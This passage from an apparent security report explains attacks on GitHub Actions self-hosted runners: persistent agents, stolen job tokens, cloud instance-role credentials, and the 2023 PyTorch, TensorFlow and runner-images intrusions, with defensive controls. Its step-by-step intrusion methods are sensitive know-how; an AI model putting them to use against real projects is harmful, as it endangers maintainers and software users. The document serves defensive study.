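Security software on the machine can also record which processes ran. Elastic's *Tampering with RUNNER_TRACKING_ID in GitHub Actions Runners* (2025), a detection rule written three days after the worm's outbreak, flags processes whose clean-up marker has an unexpected value. Pellitteri and Lo Prete see no legitimate reason for a job to disable the clean-up in this way, so false alarms should be rare. An intruder with root access may be able to disable the software, which is another reason to send alerts off the machine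 immediately.

GitHub's audit log is also separate from the runner. It records administrative changes, including the registration of new runners, and a job token limited to one repository should not be able to erase it. In 2022, however, Praetorian found that the log on the cheaper Team plan did not show workflow-run events, so an open-source project on that plan would have had to rely more on the deletable list of workflow runs.

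An owner should compare the runners registered on GitHub with the project's actual machines, because an unfamiliar name may be an intruder's computer waiting for the project's jobs. The agents that adnanthekhan and the worm used would not appear in the project's list, because they belonged to other repositories. When the worm found no GitHub token on a machine, it tried to use another victim's account, so the agent may not appear in the machine owner's personal repositories either. The owner therefore also has to check each machine for agents that nobody in the project installed.

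Network records can show that a runner contacted an unknown server or sent an unusual amount of data. Praetorian recommends an allow-list, which blocks connections to all but approved addresses. Both measures are weaker against a second agent because it connects to github.com, which every runner must reach to get its jobs. An allow-list would block many other kinds of remote control, but not this one. The records might still show one machine holding two long-lived connections to GitHub instead of one.

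### Rebuilding and removal

Scheduled rebuilding removes a foothold even if nobody has noticed it. In the model above, wiping each machine every 24 hours would limit an intruder's chance of meeting a privileged job to 21% per foothold. If the intruder arrives at a random time of day, the average is about 11%, because less than a full day usually remains before the next wipe. An intruder who regains access after every rebuild for five days has roughly the same 70% chance as one who stayed throughout, so the project also has to close the original route, for example by requiring approval for the contributor's next job.

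A rebuild should start from an image that the runner can't alter. Restoring the old container images and caches could restore the intruder's changes, and restoring the old registration file would keep a stolen key in use. Before the rebuild, the owner should stop the machine from taking jobs, because GitHub can't always guarantee that a persistent runner gets no new job while it is shutting down.

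Removing a runner through GitHub's settings can leave an attacker's changes on the machine. The removal command in GitHub's *Removing self-hosted runners* deletes the registration, the agent's configuration files and its system service. If the owner no longer has access to the machine, GitHub can remove the registration alone. Neither procedure checks for altered programs, stops unrelated background processes or disconnects a second agent that belongs to another repository.

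An owner who finds a foothold should first take the machine off the network, and investigators may want a copy of its disk before anyone wipes it. The project can then replace every repository secret that a job used on that machine since the intrusion, along with any keys stored there. If it replaces them while the machine is still taking jobs, the next job may deliver the new secrets to the same intruder. If nobody knows when the intrusion began, the safest starting point is the machine's last rebuild, which may be long ago for some persistent runners. On a second Scroll runner that Vincent tested, the agent had been running since the previous year.

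## Cloud permissions attached to runner machines

A test job from a fork gets no repository secrets and only a read-only job token, but it may still be able to change files in the project's cloud storage if the runner is a cloud machine with an instance role. The owner grants the role's permissions to the machine, so GitHub's limits on the job don't restrict those permissions.

### How a machine gets its credentials

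AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2* describes how to give permissions to virtual machines rented through Amazon's EC2 service. An administrator creates a role, lists what it permits, such as reading files in one bucket (a named store in Amazon's S3 file storage service), and attaches it to a machine at launch or later. Each machine can have only one role attached, but any number of machines can share the same role.

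A program on the machine can then request credentials from the metadata service, which returns an access key, a secret key, a session token and an expiry time. The program signs its requests to AWS with these credentials, and AWS checks each request against the role's permissions. According to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*, new credentials become available at least five minutes before the old ones expire, so a program can keep using the role for as long as the role stays attached to the running machine. Administrators can set a maximum session length for a role, but that limit doesn't apply to credentials from the metadata service.

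AWS designed instance roles so that owners would not have to copy credentials onto every server. These roles suit a web server, where the owner chose all the software. On a CI runner, some of the code comes from strangers, and the metadata service gives that code the same credentials it gives a maintainer's release script.

AWS's standard programming libraries look for these credentials automatically, so someone who writes a test may use the role without realising it. An intruder who copies all three parts of the credentials could use them on another computer until they expire, even after the owner destroys the original machine.

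Google Cloud and Azure have similar systems. Google calls the machine's identity a service account, and Azure calls it a managed identity. In both clouds, a local metadata service issues temporary tokens.

### One PyTorch job on two kinds of machine

The PyTorch code change *Grant upload-stats jobs access to S3*, from about 2023, illustrates the difference between a job's permissions and a machine's. The jobs, which uploaded test statistics, could write to S3 on PyTorch's self-hosted runners but failed on GitHub's ephemeral runners until the project gave them an AWS credential.

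The self-hosted machines most likely had an instance role. PyTorch's notes on CI statistics describe a similar split, in which jobs send their results to either S3 or GitHub's own file store, depending on their permissions.

If a fork's pull request ran on a machine with the same role, its code could probably have written to the same storage, even with a read-only job token. The potential harm would depend on what else the role allowed. False test statistics would be a nuisance, but altered software packages could reach PyTorch's users.

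### What IMDSv2 and the hop limit protect against

In 2019 AWS introduced a second version of its metadata service, IMDSv2, to stop outsiders from getting credentials through a badly configured program. For example, if a web server fetches any address that a visitor submits, a visitor could submit the metadata service's address and receive the server's credentials without running any code on it.

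With IMDSv2, a program must send a less common type of web request (PUT) to get a session token, and then include the token in every later request. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that most flaws of this kind don't let an attacker do both. The service also won't issue a token if the request's header shows that a proxy forwarded it. A token lasts up to six hours and works only on the machine that requested it.

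The hop limit restricts how far the reply with the session token can travel. Each device or program that forwards the reply subtracts one from the limit, and the reply is lost when the count reaches zero. Even the minimum limit of 1 lets the reply reach an ordinary program on the machine, because nothing has to forward it. If someone has misconfigured the machine as a router, a limit of 1 blocks the reply from reaching a computer beyond it, since the reply would have to be forwarded at least once.

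Neither protection stops a test job that runs directly on the machine. The job can send the PUT request, read the token and request the role's credentials like any legitimate program. AWS confirms that requests from the machine itself still work with a hop limit of 1. Owners should still require IMDSv2 because it protects against flawed web services on the runner, but they shouldn't rely on it to keep a contributor's code from getting the credentials.

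A firewall on the machine can let only chosen user accounts reach the metadata service, as AWS's *Limit access to the Instance Metadata Service* shows. An owner could allow an administrative account and block the one that runs jobs. On Linux, the rule disappears at a restart unless the owner saves it. The rule also fails if jobs can become root, as they could on the Scroll runner that Vincent tested, because root can remove it.

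Owners can also switch the metadata service off, which is safest if nothing on the machine needs it. But some runner templates read their startup settings from it, so owners might first have to write a different startup script.

### Containers and Kubernetes

A container can add a forwarding step between a job and the metadata service, and in that case the hop limit does restrict the job. It depends on how the container connects to the network. Latacora's *ECS on EC2* (2025) reports tests of Amazon's container service, ECS, by a security consultancy. The machines required IMDSv2 and had a hop limit of 1:

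| Container's network connection | Could it reach the machine's metadata? | How to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Docker's virtual network, the default | No | The hop limit is enough |
| Its own network interface | Yes | A setting in the ECS agent |
| The machine's own network | Yes | No practical method |

For the last of these, AWS suggests a setting that blocks the service, but Latacora found that it also stops the container from using its own role. AWS re:Post, Amazon's support site, likewise states that owners can't prevent access in this mode. AWS's usual network filters don't help with containers that have their own interface, because the metadata traffic bypasses those filters.

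Many machines don't have a hop limit of 1. Machines launched from Amazon Linux 2023, Amazon's operating system image, require IMDSv2 but have a default limit of 2 so that containers can use the service, according to AWS's *IMDSv2*. On these machines, a job in an ordinary Docker container can get the role's credentials.

Kubernetes raises the same problem on a larger scale. It runs containers in groups called pods, and several pods may share one machine, called a node. With Amazon's Kubernetes service, an owner can give each pod its own role, but AWS's *Identity and Access Management* warns that a pod can also use the node's role unless the owner blocks access to the metadata service.

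The node's role may include permissions that a test doesn't need. In the setup AWS describes, Kubernetes' networking component uses the node's role, so every pod on the node can attach and detach network interfaces and download container images from the owner's private registry. AWS recommends giving the networking component a separate role.

To block pods from the instance metadata service, AWS recommends requiring IMDSv2 and setting the hop limit to 1. According to the same guide, some of AWS's standard tools create nodes with a limit of 2 and leave the older version of the service enabled, because some applications need metadata. Owners who follow the security advice therefore have to check what their installation tool set. Pods that use the node's own network can always reach the service, according to AWS's description of pod roles, so test jobs should not run in them.

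Even a node role with few useful permissions may lead to more powerful permissions. Latacora describes an attack, ECScape, in which a container on ECS uses the machine's role to impersonate the agent that manages its containers. Amazon's control system then sends it the credentials of every container on that machine. AWS warns that a Kubernetes container with metadata access may also be able to get the roles of other pods on its node.

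PyTorch is moving jobs into containers on a Kubernetes cluster. This makes it easier to give each job a clean file system, but if the nodes have roles, the project also has to block the containers' access to the metadata service. Otherwise, a new container can use the same role as the previous container on the same node.

### Stored keys and identity federation

Projects can give jobs cloud access without an instance role, for example by storing an AWS access key as a repository secret. A fork's own pull_request job can use an instance role but cannot read the secret. Researchers took keys of this kind from PyTorch in August 2023.

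Identity federation gives a job access to the cloud without a stored key. The job requests a signed statement of its identity from GitHub that includes details such as the repository and branch. The cloud provider issues temporary credentials if the statement meets conditions set by the owner. Gruntwork's *IAM Role for GitHub Actions* recommends this method partly because a leaked permanent key may go unnoticed.

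| Source of cloud access | Programs that can use it | After someone copies the credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Instance role | Any that can reach the metadata service | They expire, but an intruder still on the machine can get more |
| Stored access key | The jobs that receive it, and any program that can spy on them | The key works until the owner replaces it |
| Federation | The jobs that meet the owner's conditions, and any program that can spy on them | They expire, and the intruder has to wait for another such job |

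A job needs the "id-token: write" permission to request the identity statement, and an ordinary pull_request job from a fork doesn't get it. *Fix missing id-token write in upload stats* (Do, 2024) added this permission to PyTorch's statistics workflow in July 2024. The project had probably begun to replace stored keys with federation for that task.

Federation only helps if the owner writes narrow conditions. If the conditions accept any branch of the repository, someone with a stolen contributor account could push a branch and run a job that gets the credentials. A condition that accepts only the main branch or a protected release environment is safer.

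Switching the release job to federation doesn't remove the machine's old instance role. Until the owner removes that role, every job on the machine can still use it to reach the same storage as the release job.

### Three classes of runner

Cloud Posse, a company that designs AWS systems, suggests using different runners for different permissions in *Decide on IAM Roles for GitHub Action Runners*. A runner for simple tests might have no IAM role, while others could reach a development account, a container registry or storage buckets. The company points out that third-party actions (ready-made steps that many workflows download) get whatever access the runner has.

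Suppose a project has 50 machines on AWS in three classes. It has 40 test runners with no role, 8 build runners that can read and write a shared cache of compiled code, and 2 release runners that can read and write the storage from which users download packages. With this division, untrusted code could do the following in the cloud:

| Class | What it could read | What it could alter |
|---|---|---|
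| Test (40 machines) | No project storage | No project storage |
| Build (8 machines) | Compiled code in the cache | Compiled code that later builds use |
| Release (2 machines) | Packages, including any not yet announced | Packages that users download |

A contributor's code on a test runner can still alter that machine's disk and contact other computers on its network. It can also get one AWS credential, for the "instance identity role" that AWS automatically creates for every EC2 machine. Only a few AWS services accept this credential, such as the one that updates a machine's login keys, and it doesn't give access to the project's buckets.

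Data theft from a build runner is a minor concern for an open-source project, since most of the cached code comes from public files. Altering the cache is more serious if release builds also use it, and separate roles don't prevent this. The project also needs separate caches, or a rule like vLLM's that lets only main-branch builders write to the shared cache.

Release runners should never run a fork's code, but untrusted code can still reach them through an infected dependency. Permission to upload a file to S3 normally includes permission to replace an existing file of the same name. The owner can limit the damage by keeping old versions of each package and denying the runners permission to delete them.

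Now suppose the administrator attaches one role to all 50 machines to save work. The role must include every permission that any of the machines needs. All 50 can then alter the cache, up from 8, and packages, up from 2, including the 40 machines dedicated to running code from pull requests.

The shared role also removes the intruder's wait for a privileged job, which averaged 100 hours per machine in the earlier model. The first test job can replace a package within minutes. Making the test runners ephemeral would not prevent this, because each new machine would start with the same role.

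A shared role can also become more dangerous without any change to the workflow files. When an administrator changes a role, AWS applies the change to every machine that has that role. If someone adds permission to upload packages so that a release will work, all the test runners that share the role get that permission too.

AWS has a tool that drafts a narrower policy for a role based on the permissions the role has used over a period. It would work well only after the owner gives each of the three runner classes its own role. If the classes share a role, the usage record would combine their activity, so the drafted policy would still let test runners upload packages.

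IREE, an open-source compiler for machine-learning models, has used a similar division on Google Cloud. An undated copy of IREE's *GitHub Self-Hosted Runner Configuration* describes two groups of ephemeral runners, one for proposed changes and one for merged code. Each group has its own service account and its own bucket for passing files between jobs, and neither account can open the other group's bucket. A script on the runners for merged code refuses jobs that start on a `pull_request` event. This keeps an outsider from using that group's account just by naming its label.

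A job that doesn't specify one of IREE's runner groups may run on either kind of machine, and IREE had no solution except to write and review workflow files carefully. If a job for merged code ran with too few permissions, it would probably fail visibly. It is harder to notice when a job for unmerged code has too many permissions, because the job would work.

### Default roles in runner templates

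Many owners use a template to create the machines and their permissions instead of writing roles themselves. One such template, from an open-source project for running GitHub jobs on AWS, grants few permissions by default. According to a June 2025 copy of GitHub AWS Runners' *Runner module (main)*, a machine can fetch and delete its registration token, read its own tags and shut itself down. The template requires IMDSv2 and sets the hop limit to 1.

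A job submitted by a stranger could do little with this role beyond shutting down its own machine, which would interrupt a test. It might also read the registration token if the startup script hadn't already deleted it. But owners can attach any other AWS policy to the role with one setting, and another setting, for remote debugging, adds more permissions. The template also reuses runners by default, although its documentation strongly recommends ephemeral ones.

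The credential that creates registration tokens can also be used to manage the organisation's runners, so storing it on the runners would give that power to any job that could read it. IREE keeps the credential in a separate service, which gives each machine a much more limited token.

PyTorch keeps its own AWS runner templates in *test-infra*, its public repository of CI tools. These templates may not share the narrow defaults of GitHub AWS Runners, and PyTorch's self-hosted machines could evidently write to S3 in about 2023. To find out what a test runner can do, an owner has to check the role on the running machines as well as the template, since someone may have added permissions later.

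### Malware that collects machine credentials

In June 2026 Microsoft reported on Miasma, malware that attackers put into 32 npm packages published under a Red Hat name. It ran automatically when a package was installed. On AWS it requested role credentials from the metadata services for virtual machines and containers. On Google Cloud it took service-account tokens, and on Azure it took tokens for managing cloud resources and reading stored passwords. It also ran on Windows and macOS, but Linux CI runners appeared to be the main target.

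Microsoft's account shows what the malware could collect, but not how many instance credentials the attackers obtained. It is still strong evidence that criminals now routinely look for instance roles, alongside passwords and GitHub tokens. As with Shai-Hulud 2.0, ephemeral runners would not prevent the theft, because the malware needs only one job to steal the credentials.

Miasma also shows that federation saves a project from storing a permanent publishing key, but whoever controls the CI pipeline can still request valid credentials. The attackers had compromised the Red Hat project's pipeline and published the packages through its own federated workflow. The malware then looked on other machines for the tokens that jobs use to request identity statements.

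Google threat researchers Vanderlee and Carrera (2026) describe a related campaign in *Batten Down Your Packages*. They report that a group known as TeamPCP infected packages on npm, PyPI (the main Python registry) and Docker Hub between February and May 2026, usually to install programs that steal credentials. In some cases the group tried to move from compromised AI software into the victim's wider network. It sold stolen data or worked with extortion gangs. They don't specify how much of this involved instance roles, so the campaign is weaker evidence on that point than Miasma.

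An owner who adopts both of the recommended measures, federated credentials and single-use runners, should also remove the instance role from any runner that doesn't need it.

For runners that do need a role, Microsoft's guidance includes a search for build programs that contact the metadata service. The search will also find legitimate jobs, since AWS's libraries contact the service automatically. Its results are clearer on a test runner with no role, where few jobs need to request credentials.

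## The PyTorch intrusion of August 2023

In August 2023, the security researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan obtained credentials that could be used to change PyTorch's code and releases. Starting with a typo correction, they gained control of a test machine, copied a write token from a later job on it, and used such tokens to extract secrets from a different workflow. They reported the flaw to Meta on 9 August, and Stawinski published an account on 11 January 2024.

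Khan is the researcher adnanthekhan, who had broken into GitHub's own runners a month earlier. Khan then suspected that many projects had the same weakness and teamed up with Stawinski, a colleague at Praetorian, to look for others that offered bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws). PyTorch was one of their first targets, according to SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain*. PyTorch began at Meta and has since moved to the Linux Foundation, but Meta's bounty programme handled the report. As of version 2.6, PyTorch still referred researchers to Meta's rules and rewards.

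### What the public logs revealed

The researchers worked out much of their route before they sent PyTorch any code. Khan and Stawinski explain in *Self Hosted GitHub Runners*, the slides for a 2024 conference talk, that anyone can download a public repository's run logs. A log can show a runner's name and labels, the job token's permissions and whether the project reuses the machine.

The researchers used Gato, a tool that Khan and two Praetorian colleagues had released in January 2023, to search PyTorch's logs and workflow files. They found several persistent runners, including one named worker-rocm-amd-30, which suggests a machine with AMD GPUs. They also saw in old pull requests that tests from previous contributors had started without approval, so PyTorch was probably using GitHub's default approval setting.

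Workflow files also name the secrets that each job uses, but not their values. PyTorch's files named AWS keys for uploading releases, a token for the package manager conda, and personal access tokens for bot accounts. The researchers could therefore choose which credentials to pursue before they had any access.

PyTorch could not easily have hidden this information, because outside contributors need the logs to see why their tests failed. But maintainers can run the same search on their own repositories, and they can check the approval setting directly instead of guessing it from old pull requests.

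### From a typo to control of a machine

The researchers' first contribution corrected a typo in a documentation file. After a maintainer merged it, their account no longer needed approval to run workflows. They then opened a second pull request, which changed a workflow so that it ran their own program on PyTorch's self-hosted machines.

GitHub's strictest approval setting would have held this second pull request until someone with write access had looked at it. A careful reviewer would have had a good chance of noticing the problem, because the change replaced a routine code check with a program from outside the repository.

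Stawinski's example of the altered workflow lists an ARM machine with Linux, an Intel machine for benchmarks and a Windows machine. However, the researchers confirmed their control of a machine called jenkins-worker-rocm-amd-34. Stawinski does not explain how it relates to the other three, so it is unclear how many machines they captured.

Their program installed a second copy of GitHub's agent, as Khan had done in July, and this kept their access open after the job ended. The method worked because PyTorch reused the machine. On an ephemeral runner, the researchers could have run code only until their test finished and could not have waited for someone else's job.

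They also had root access to the ROCm machine, which was probably more than they needed to copy a job token.

Another researcher, Marcus Young, had already run code on a single PyTorch runner earlier in 2023 and received a $10,000 bounty, but he did not go on to collect credentials as Stawinski and Khan did. They knew that organisations often gave vague replies to reports like Young's, since control of one test machine doesn't in itself show that an attacker could harm the project's users, so they set out to show what an attacker could do next.

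### A write token from a later job

The researchers' job had only a fork's read-only token, so it could not change anything in PyTorch's repository. They needed a token from one of the project's own jobs.

According to PyTorch's logs, its periodic workflow also ran on the ROCm machine the researchers controlled, with a token that had extensive write permissions. The workflow ran every few hours, so an intruder would probably not have had to wait long for such a token. The researchers waited for a job that used one and copied the token from the file where the checkout step had saved it.

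PyTorch's test jobs had no obvious need for permission to change the repository. They may have had it by default, because GitHub's read-only default applied only to newer repositories and organisations. When GitHub released a tool that recommends narrower permissions, it reported that a significant number of workflows still had unneeded write access because of their default settings.

Read-only tokens in PyTorch's test jobs would have made the foothold much less useful. The researchers could still have altered later tests or waited for a repository secret to reach the runner, but they could not have used a test job's token to change a release or start another workflow.

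The token was short-lived, but PyTorch ran so many workflows that the researchers could take another, and they did so for the next stage of the attack. They had also developed ways to make a job last longer.

They used the first token to delete the records of the runs their pull request had started, so outsiders can't check Stawinski's account against those records.

They then added Stawinski's name to the title of the PyTorch 2.0.1 release on GitHub as proof of access. An attacker could have attached a harmful file to the release and told users to download it. This would probably have reached fewer users than tampering with the packages in a registry, because people who installed PyTorch from a registry would not have received the file.

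### Secrets from a machine they never controlled

The researchers next wanted the bots' personal access tokens. PyTorch's weekly workflow used two of them, but it ran on a GitHub-hosted runner, so the researchers could not capture the tokens from that workflow by waiting on the ROCm machine.

The workflow had these tokens because it automated the routine task of updating PyTorch's records of which versions of certain related projects it works with. PyTorch's *update_commit_hashes.py*, an older script for this task, opens a pull request with the new version and then approves it using the token of an account called pytorchbot. Automating the approval saved maintainers some work but required giving the job a credential that could approve code.

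With the stolen job token, the researchers could reach this workflow from the test machine. The token gave them permission to change code on unprotected branches and to start workflows. GitHub doesn't let a job token edit workflow files, which should make it harder for a thief to rewrite a workflow to reveal its secrets. But the weekly workflow ran a script stored elsewhere in the repository, and the researchers could use the token to change that script.

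The researchers created a branch with an altered copy of the script and started the weekly workflow on that branch. GitHub set up a clean machine, gave the job its usual secrets and ran the altered script. The script wrote the two personal access tokens to the public log, encrypted so that only the researchers could read them.

The researchers stole the job tokens from self-hosted runners, but not the personal access tokens. Short accounts of the intrusion can blur this distinction. Willison (2024), in *How We Executed a Critical Supply Chain Attack on PyTorch*, says the researchers stole credentials from self-hosted runners.

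Moving every job that uses secrets to an ephemeral machine is not enough to protect them. PyTorch's weekly workflow already ran on one, and the researchers still got its secrets. A project also has to check what the job tokens on its test machines can do elsewhere in the repository, including which workflows they can start and which scripts they can change.

Khan had found a similar route at GitHub in July. One workflow in the runner-images repository ran on a GitHub-hosted machine and used an employee's token to approve pull requests. According to Khan, someone with a write token from the self-hosted machines could have started that workflow with harmful input and stolen the employee's token. He described this route in his report but didn't try it. At PyTorch, the two researchers showed that this kind of attack worked.

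Removing either of the job token's two permissions would probably have stopped the researchers from running their script through the weekly workflow. If the token had only been able to start workflows, GitHub would have run PyTorch's original script. If it had only been able to change code, the researchers could have put their script on a branch but not started the weekly workflow there.

PyTorch could also have kept the secrets in a deployment environment that only jobs on protected branches could use. The job on the researchers' new branch would have run without them. Probably in 2023, PyTorch's *Use GitHub environment to access to secrets* moved secrets into environments for a separate benchmark repository. Its stated purpose was to "enhance our security model", so it may have been a response to the report or routine maintenance.

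### What the stolen credentials could reach

The researchers used Gato to check the two personal access tokens. The tokens gave access to more than 93 repositories in the PyTorch organisation, including many private ones, and administrative control of several. A job token works only for the repository that runs the job, so the bots' tokens gave the researchers much wider access.

The tokens might also have let the researchers add code to PyTorch's protected main branch. One bot account could have proposed a change, a second could have approved it, and the researchers could then have asked the project's merge bot to merge it. They did not try this, but Stawinski inferred from earlier pull requests in the repository that it would work.

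Praetorian's *Grand Theft Actions*, the abstract of a later talk about the research, states less cautiously that the researchers could contribute directly to the main branch. It offers no further evidence, so it is safer to treat this route as plausible but untested.

An attacker who wanted less attention could have changed one of the smaller repositories that PyTorch uses. Stawinski thought reviewers were less likely to examine changes there closely.

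The researchers then used a similar method to get a set of AWS keys belonging to an AWS user also called pytorchbot. With these keys they listed the contents of a storage bucket named "pytorch", which held released PyTorch packages, and confirmed that they could write to it. They did not know which download sites took packages from that bucket. An attacker might have been able to send altered software to PyTorch's users this way, but it isn't possible to estimate how many would have received it.

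The researchers believed they could have taken PyTorch's other AWS keys and tokens, but they stopped because they thought they had shown enough and wanted to report the flaw quickly.

### What the intrusion did not show

The AWS keys the researchers stole were repository secrets. The researchers did not show that they could use an instance role, and Stawinski doesn't mention any attempt to get credentials from a metadata service.

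The captured ROCm machine probably had no AWS role to use, since PyTorch had listed its ROCm runners as the only ones not hosted on AWS. The project might have moved them to AWS by August 2023, but nothing in Stawinski's account suggests that it had.

Some of PyTorch's other self-hosted runners could write to S3 around this time, probably through an instance role. If the researchers had looked for a role on one of those machines, they might have reached some of the project's storage without stealing a job token or a repository secret, but this is a guess. The intrusion is good evidence that storing cloud keys as repository secrets is dangerous, but it provides no direct evidence about instance roles.

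The researchers did not show that they could reach a training cluster. The ROCm machine tested proposed changes to PyTorch, and the fact that it had GPUs does not mean it was part of a system used to train large models. Stawinski describes checking the machine's files, network settings and root access, but not connecting to other computers on its network.

They also did not report finding private model weights. Stawinski wrote that the AWS bucket contained many sensitive files, but identified only PyTorch releases among them. The contents of the private repositories are unknown, and some could have held weights or passwords for other systems, but there is no evidence that they did.

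Organisations install PyTorch on their training clusters, so an attacker might have reached those clusters through a harmful PyTorch release. The researchers did not publish an altered package, so they did not test whether anyone would have noticed the alteration before installing the package.

### Which controls would have stopped it

Khan and Stawinski blame the combination of the default approval setting, a persistent runner on a public repository, and job tokens or secrets with too many permissions. They consider each a departure from good practice that becomes much more dangerous alongside the others. The table shows how much each control would have helped PyTorch.

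| Control | What it would have prevented | What an intruder might still have done |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for all outside contributors | The unreviewed job on PyTorch's machines | Hidden harmful code in a change that a maintainer approved |
| Ephemeral test runners | Waiting on the machine for a later job's token | Run code during one test and used any role attached to the machine |
| Read-only tokens for test jobs | Editing releases and starting the weekly workflow | Altered later tests or taken any repository secrets that they received |
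| Secrets available only to protected branches | Disclosure of the bots' tokens and the AWS keys | Edited releases with a job token |
| Bot tokens limited to one repository | Access to the other repositories | Approved changes in that repository |

Any of the first three would have stopped the researchers before they got the personal access tokens. Stawinski considers the stricter approval setting an obvious choice for any public repository with self-hosted runners. It is the easiest of the three to adopt, but it gives maintainers more runs to review. Ephemeral runners avoid that work but can reduce the number of machines available for tests.

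Read-only tokens may have given PyTorch the most protection for the effort. They don't delay contributors or require more hardware, although someone has to find the few jobs that need write access. They would also have limited the damage from an intruder who got in another way, such as through an infected package.

Willison suggests that GitHub could add a button that approves only the current run, separate from one that also allows future runs. This would make it clearer to maintainers how much access they were granting. But maintainers would not have seen the new button on the researchers' second pull request, because the researchers' account became exempt from approval when PyTorch merged their typo fix. For the button to appear, GitHub would also have to stop treating a merge as permission for later runs.

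### Meta's response and the dispute over the fix

Meta received the report on 9 August and said the next day that it had sent the report to the appropriate product team. The researchers asked for an update on 8 September, and Meta replied four days later that it had none.

On 16 October, 68 days after the report, Meta told them "we consider the issue mitigated" and invited them to say if they disagreed. They replied the same day that they did not think PyTorch had fully fixed the problem. They asked again on 1 November and learned on 21 November that Meta had contacted a team member for an update.

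After the researchers sent a sharper message on 7 December, Meta said that the flaw was already mitigated and that the delay concerned the bounty. On 15 December it awarded them $5,000 plus 10% for late payment, $5,500 in total. It also described the steps it had taken after the report and offered a call to discuss them, which the researchers declined.

GitHub was quicker to act at first, making initial changes within three days of Khan's July report, but it did not close the case and pay the bounty until 14 November. Meta may also have made some changes long before October, since Stawinski's timeline records when Meta told the researchers about its fixes, not when PyTorch made them.

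The award was little more than half of Young's, even though Stawinski and Khan had demonstrated far more serious consequences. Stawinski gives no reason for the difference. Meta may have decided that it already knew about the underlying weakness from Young's report, but that would mean PyTorch had left it open. Stawinski argues that the project should have secured its runners after that report.

It is hard to tell who was right about the October fix. Stawinski wrote in January 2024 that PyTorch had chosen to add a layer of controls instead of requiring approval for previous contributors' pull requests, but acknowledged that the researchers had not studied the new controls closely enough to judge them. Meta explained its changes privately, and Stawinski did not publish the details.

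PyTorch's maintainers explained some of their reasoning in *Document CI/CD security philosophy*, a later addition to the project's security policy. They do not mention the intrusion, but they warn that an outsider could gain remote access to a reused runner and wait there for a release build. They present approval mainly as a way to stop strangers from misusing expensive hardware.

Some of PyTorch's rules correspond closely to what the researchers did. The project no longer permits packages on its GitHub release pages, because anyone with write permission could replace them. It also keeps the credentials for publishing to the main package registries out of GitHub's secret storage, even though this adds a manual step to each release.

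PyTorch seems to have adopted the researchers' main recommendation by requiring approval for non-members, though it exempts regular contributors. Under this rule, an account whose only merged contribution is a typo fix would need a maintainer's approval before its next pull request could run on PyTorch's machines.

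## The same exposure in other projects

Other large projects had the same weaknesses as PyTorch. In July 2023, Khan used them to break into GitHub's runner-images repository. Khan and Stawinski also planned an attack on TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, but reported the flaw instead of using it. In Microsoft's DeepSpeed, the weaknesses led to a server joined to a corporate domain. In 2026, attackers went after credentials in GitHub workflows on a much larger scale, but the best-documented campaigns gained access in other ways.

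The table compares TensorFlow and runner-images:

| | TensorFlow | runner-images |
|---|---|---|
| Who could run code without approval | Probably anyone with one merged change | Anyone with one merged change |
| Whether the machine persisted | Almost certainly, judging by public logs | Yes, Khan kept control for five days |
| What it could reach | A write token and a credential for publishing packages | A write token and administrator passwords for GitHub's build systems |
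| What the researchers demonstrated | Nothing on the machine itself | Control of the machines and theft of credentials |
| What they inferred | Every step of the attack | Tampering with the images that GitHub's own runners use |
| Fix | Approval for all fork pull requests, and read-only tokens on self-hosted runners | A series of changes to the repository, starting three days after the report |

### TensorFlow

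Praetorian's *TensorFlow Supply Chain Compromise via Self-Hosted Runner Attack* describes the planned attack. Khan and Stawinski decided not to carry it out because it might have disrupted Google's systems, so they relied on public records.

The search tool Gato found a self-hosted runner that built and tested TensorFlow for ARM processors. Old pull requests showed that tests from previous contributors had started without approval. TensorFlow had more than 3,400 contributors, and an attacker could have become one by fixing a typo or stolen an existing contributor's account.

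The logs also suggested that the project reused the machine. Several workflows had run on a runner named runner6, and one of them had a step that stopped old Docker containers, which a fresh machine would not have had.

One test workflow on this runner used a job token with extensive write permissions. An intruder could have waited for that token and used it to add harmful files to TensorFlow's releases on GitHub. The token could not have changed the protected main branches directly, so the intruder would have had to hide code in an unprotected branch and hope that a maintainer merged it.

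A release workflow on the same runner received a credential for uploading TensorFlow packages to PyPI. An intruder on the runner could have waited for a release and published a harmful package under the project's name. In this respect TensorFlow was more exposed than PyTorch, where the researchers never obtained a credential for a package registry.

A personal access token for one of TensorFlow's bots never reached the self-hosted machines. Praetorian expected to get it by using a stolen job token to start the workflow that held it. That workflow inserted text from an input field directly into a command, so whoever started it could have added their own command.

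Nobody tested any of these steps, and nobody could tell from the logs what else the runner could reach on its network. But Khan and Stawinski had read PyTorch's logs in the same way, and their predictions proved correct when they tried the attack there. Google also accepted the report as a supply-chain compromise without a demonstration.

Google received the report on 1 August 2023 and changed the approval setting that month. It marked the case as fixed on 20 December, after closing all the related tickets.

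Praetorian does not mention any change to the PyPI workflow or the reuse of machines. If neither changed, an intruder whose code got past a reviewer could still have waited for the PyPI credential, because a read-only job token does not protect a repository secret.

### GitHub's runner-images

According to adnanthekhan, the runner-images repository's self-hosted runners were exposed from February to 25 July 2023. Some built the Linux and Windows images, and others built the macOS images. Khan's pull request ran on both kinds, and six copies of the agent connected back to a repository Khan controlled.

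From there Khan took a write token and administrator credentials for vCenter, the VMware system that managed the virtual machines for the macOS builds. Khan confirmed that the runner could reach vCenter's web page but did not log in. The build jobs also used Azure credentials for a storage account that held finished images.

Khan did not try to alter an image, but believed the write token was enough to change code in an open pull request and start a workflow that would approve and merge it. GitHub released new images weekly and the code changed quickly, so a small alteration might well have gone unnoticed. However, the images built on these machines may not have been the ones GitHub put into production, and Khan acknowledged that only GitHub knew what other checks an attacker would have faced.

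If the attack had worked, single-use machines would not have protected GitHub's customers. Every hosted runner starts from one of these images, so each new machine would have contained the attacker's code.

GitHub did not notice the intrusion before Khan reported it on 22 July. Khan removed the remaining agents four days later, once GitHub had begun to fix the repository.

### DeepSpeed and the corporate network

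DeepSpeed is Microsoft's library for training models across many GPUs. A corporate domain is a group of computers and user accounts that a company manages centrally. A server joined to a domain normally has its own account there, and a program with full control of the server can use that account to look up other computers and users.

An intruder on such a server could therefore explore the company's network without stealing a job token or a repository secret. Read-only tokens, which were half of TensorFlow's fix, would not prevent this. The owner would have to keep test machines out of the domain and on a network that cannot reach it.

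Belonging to a domain does not by itself let a server log in to other machines. The DeepSpeed finding shows that a test project can lead into a corporate network, but it is not evidence that anyone could have reached a training cluster or private model weights from there.

### How common the exposure is

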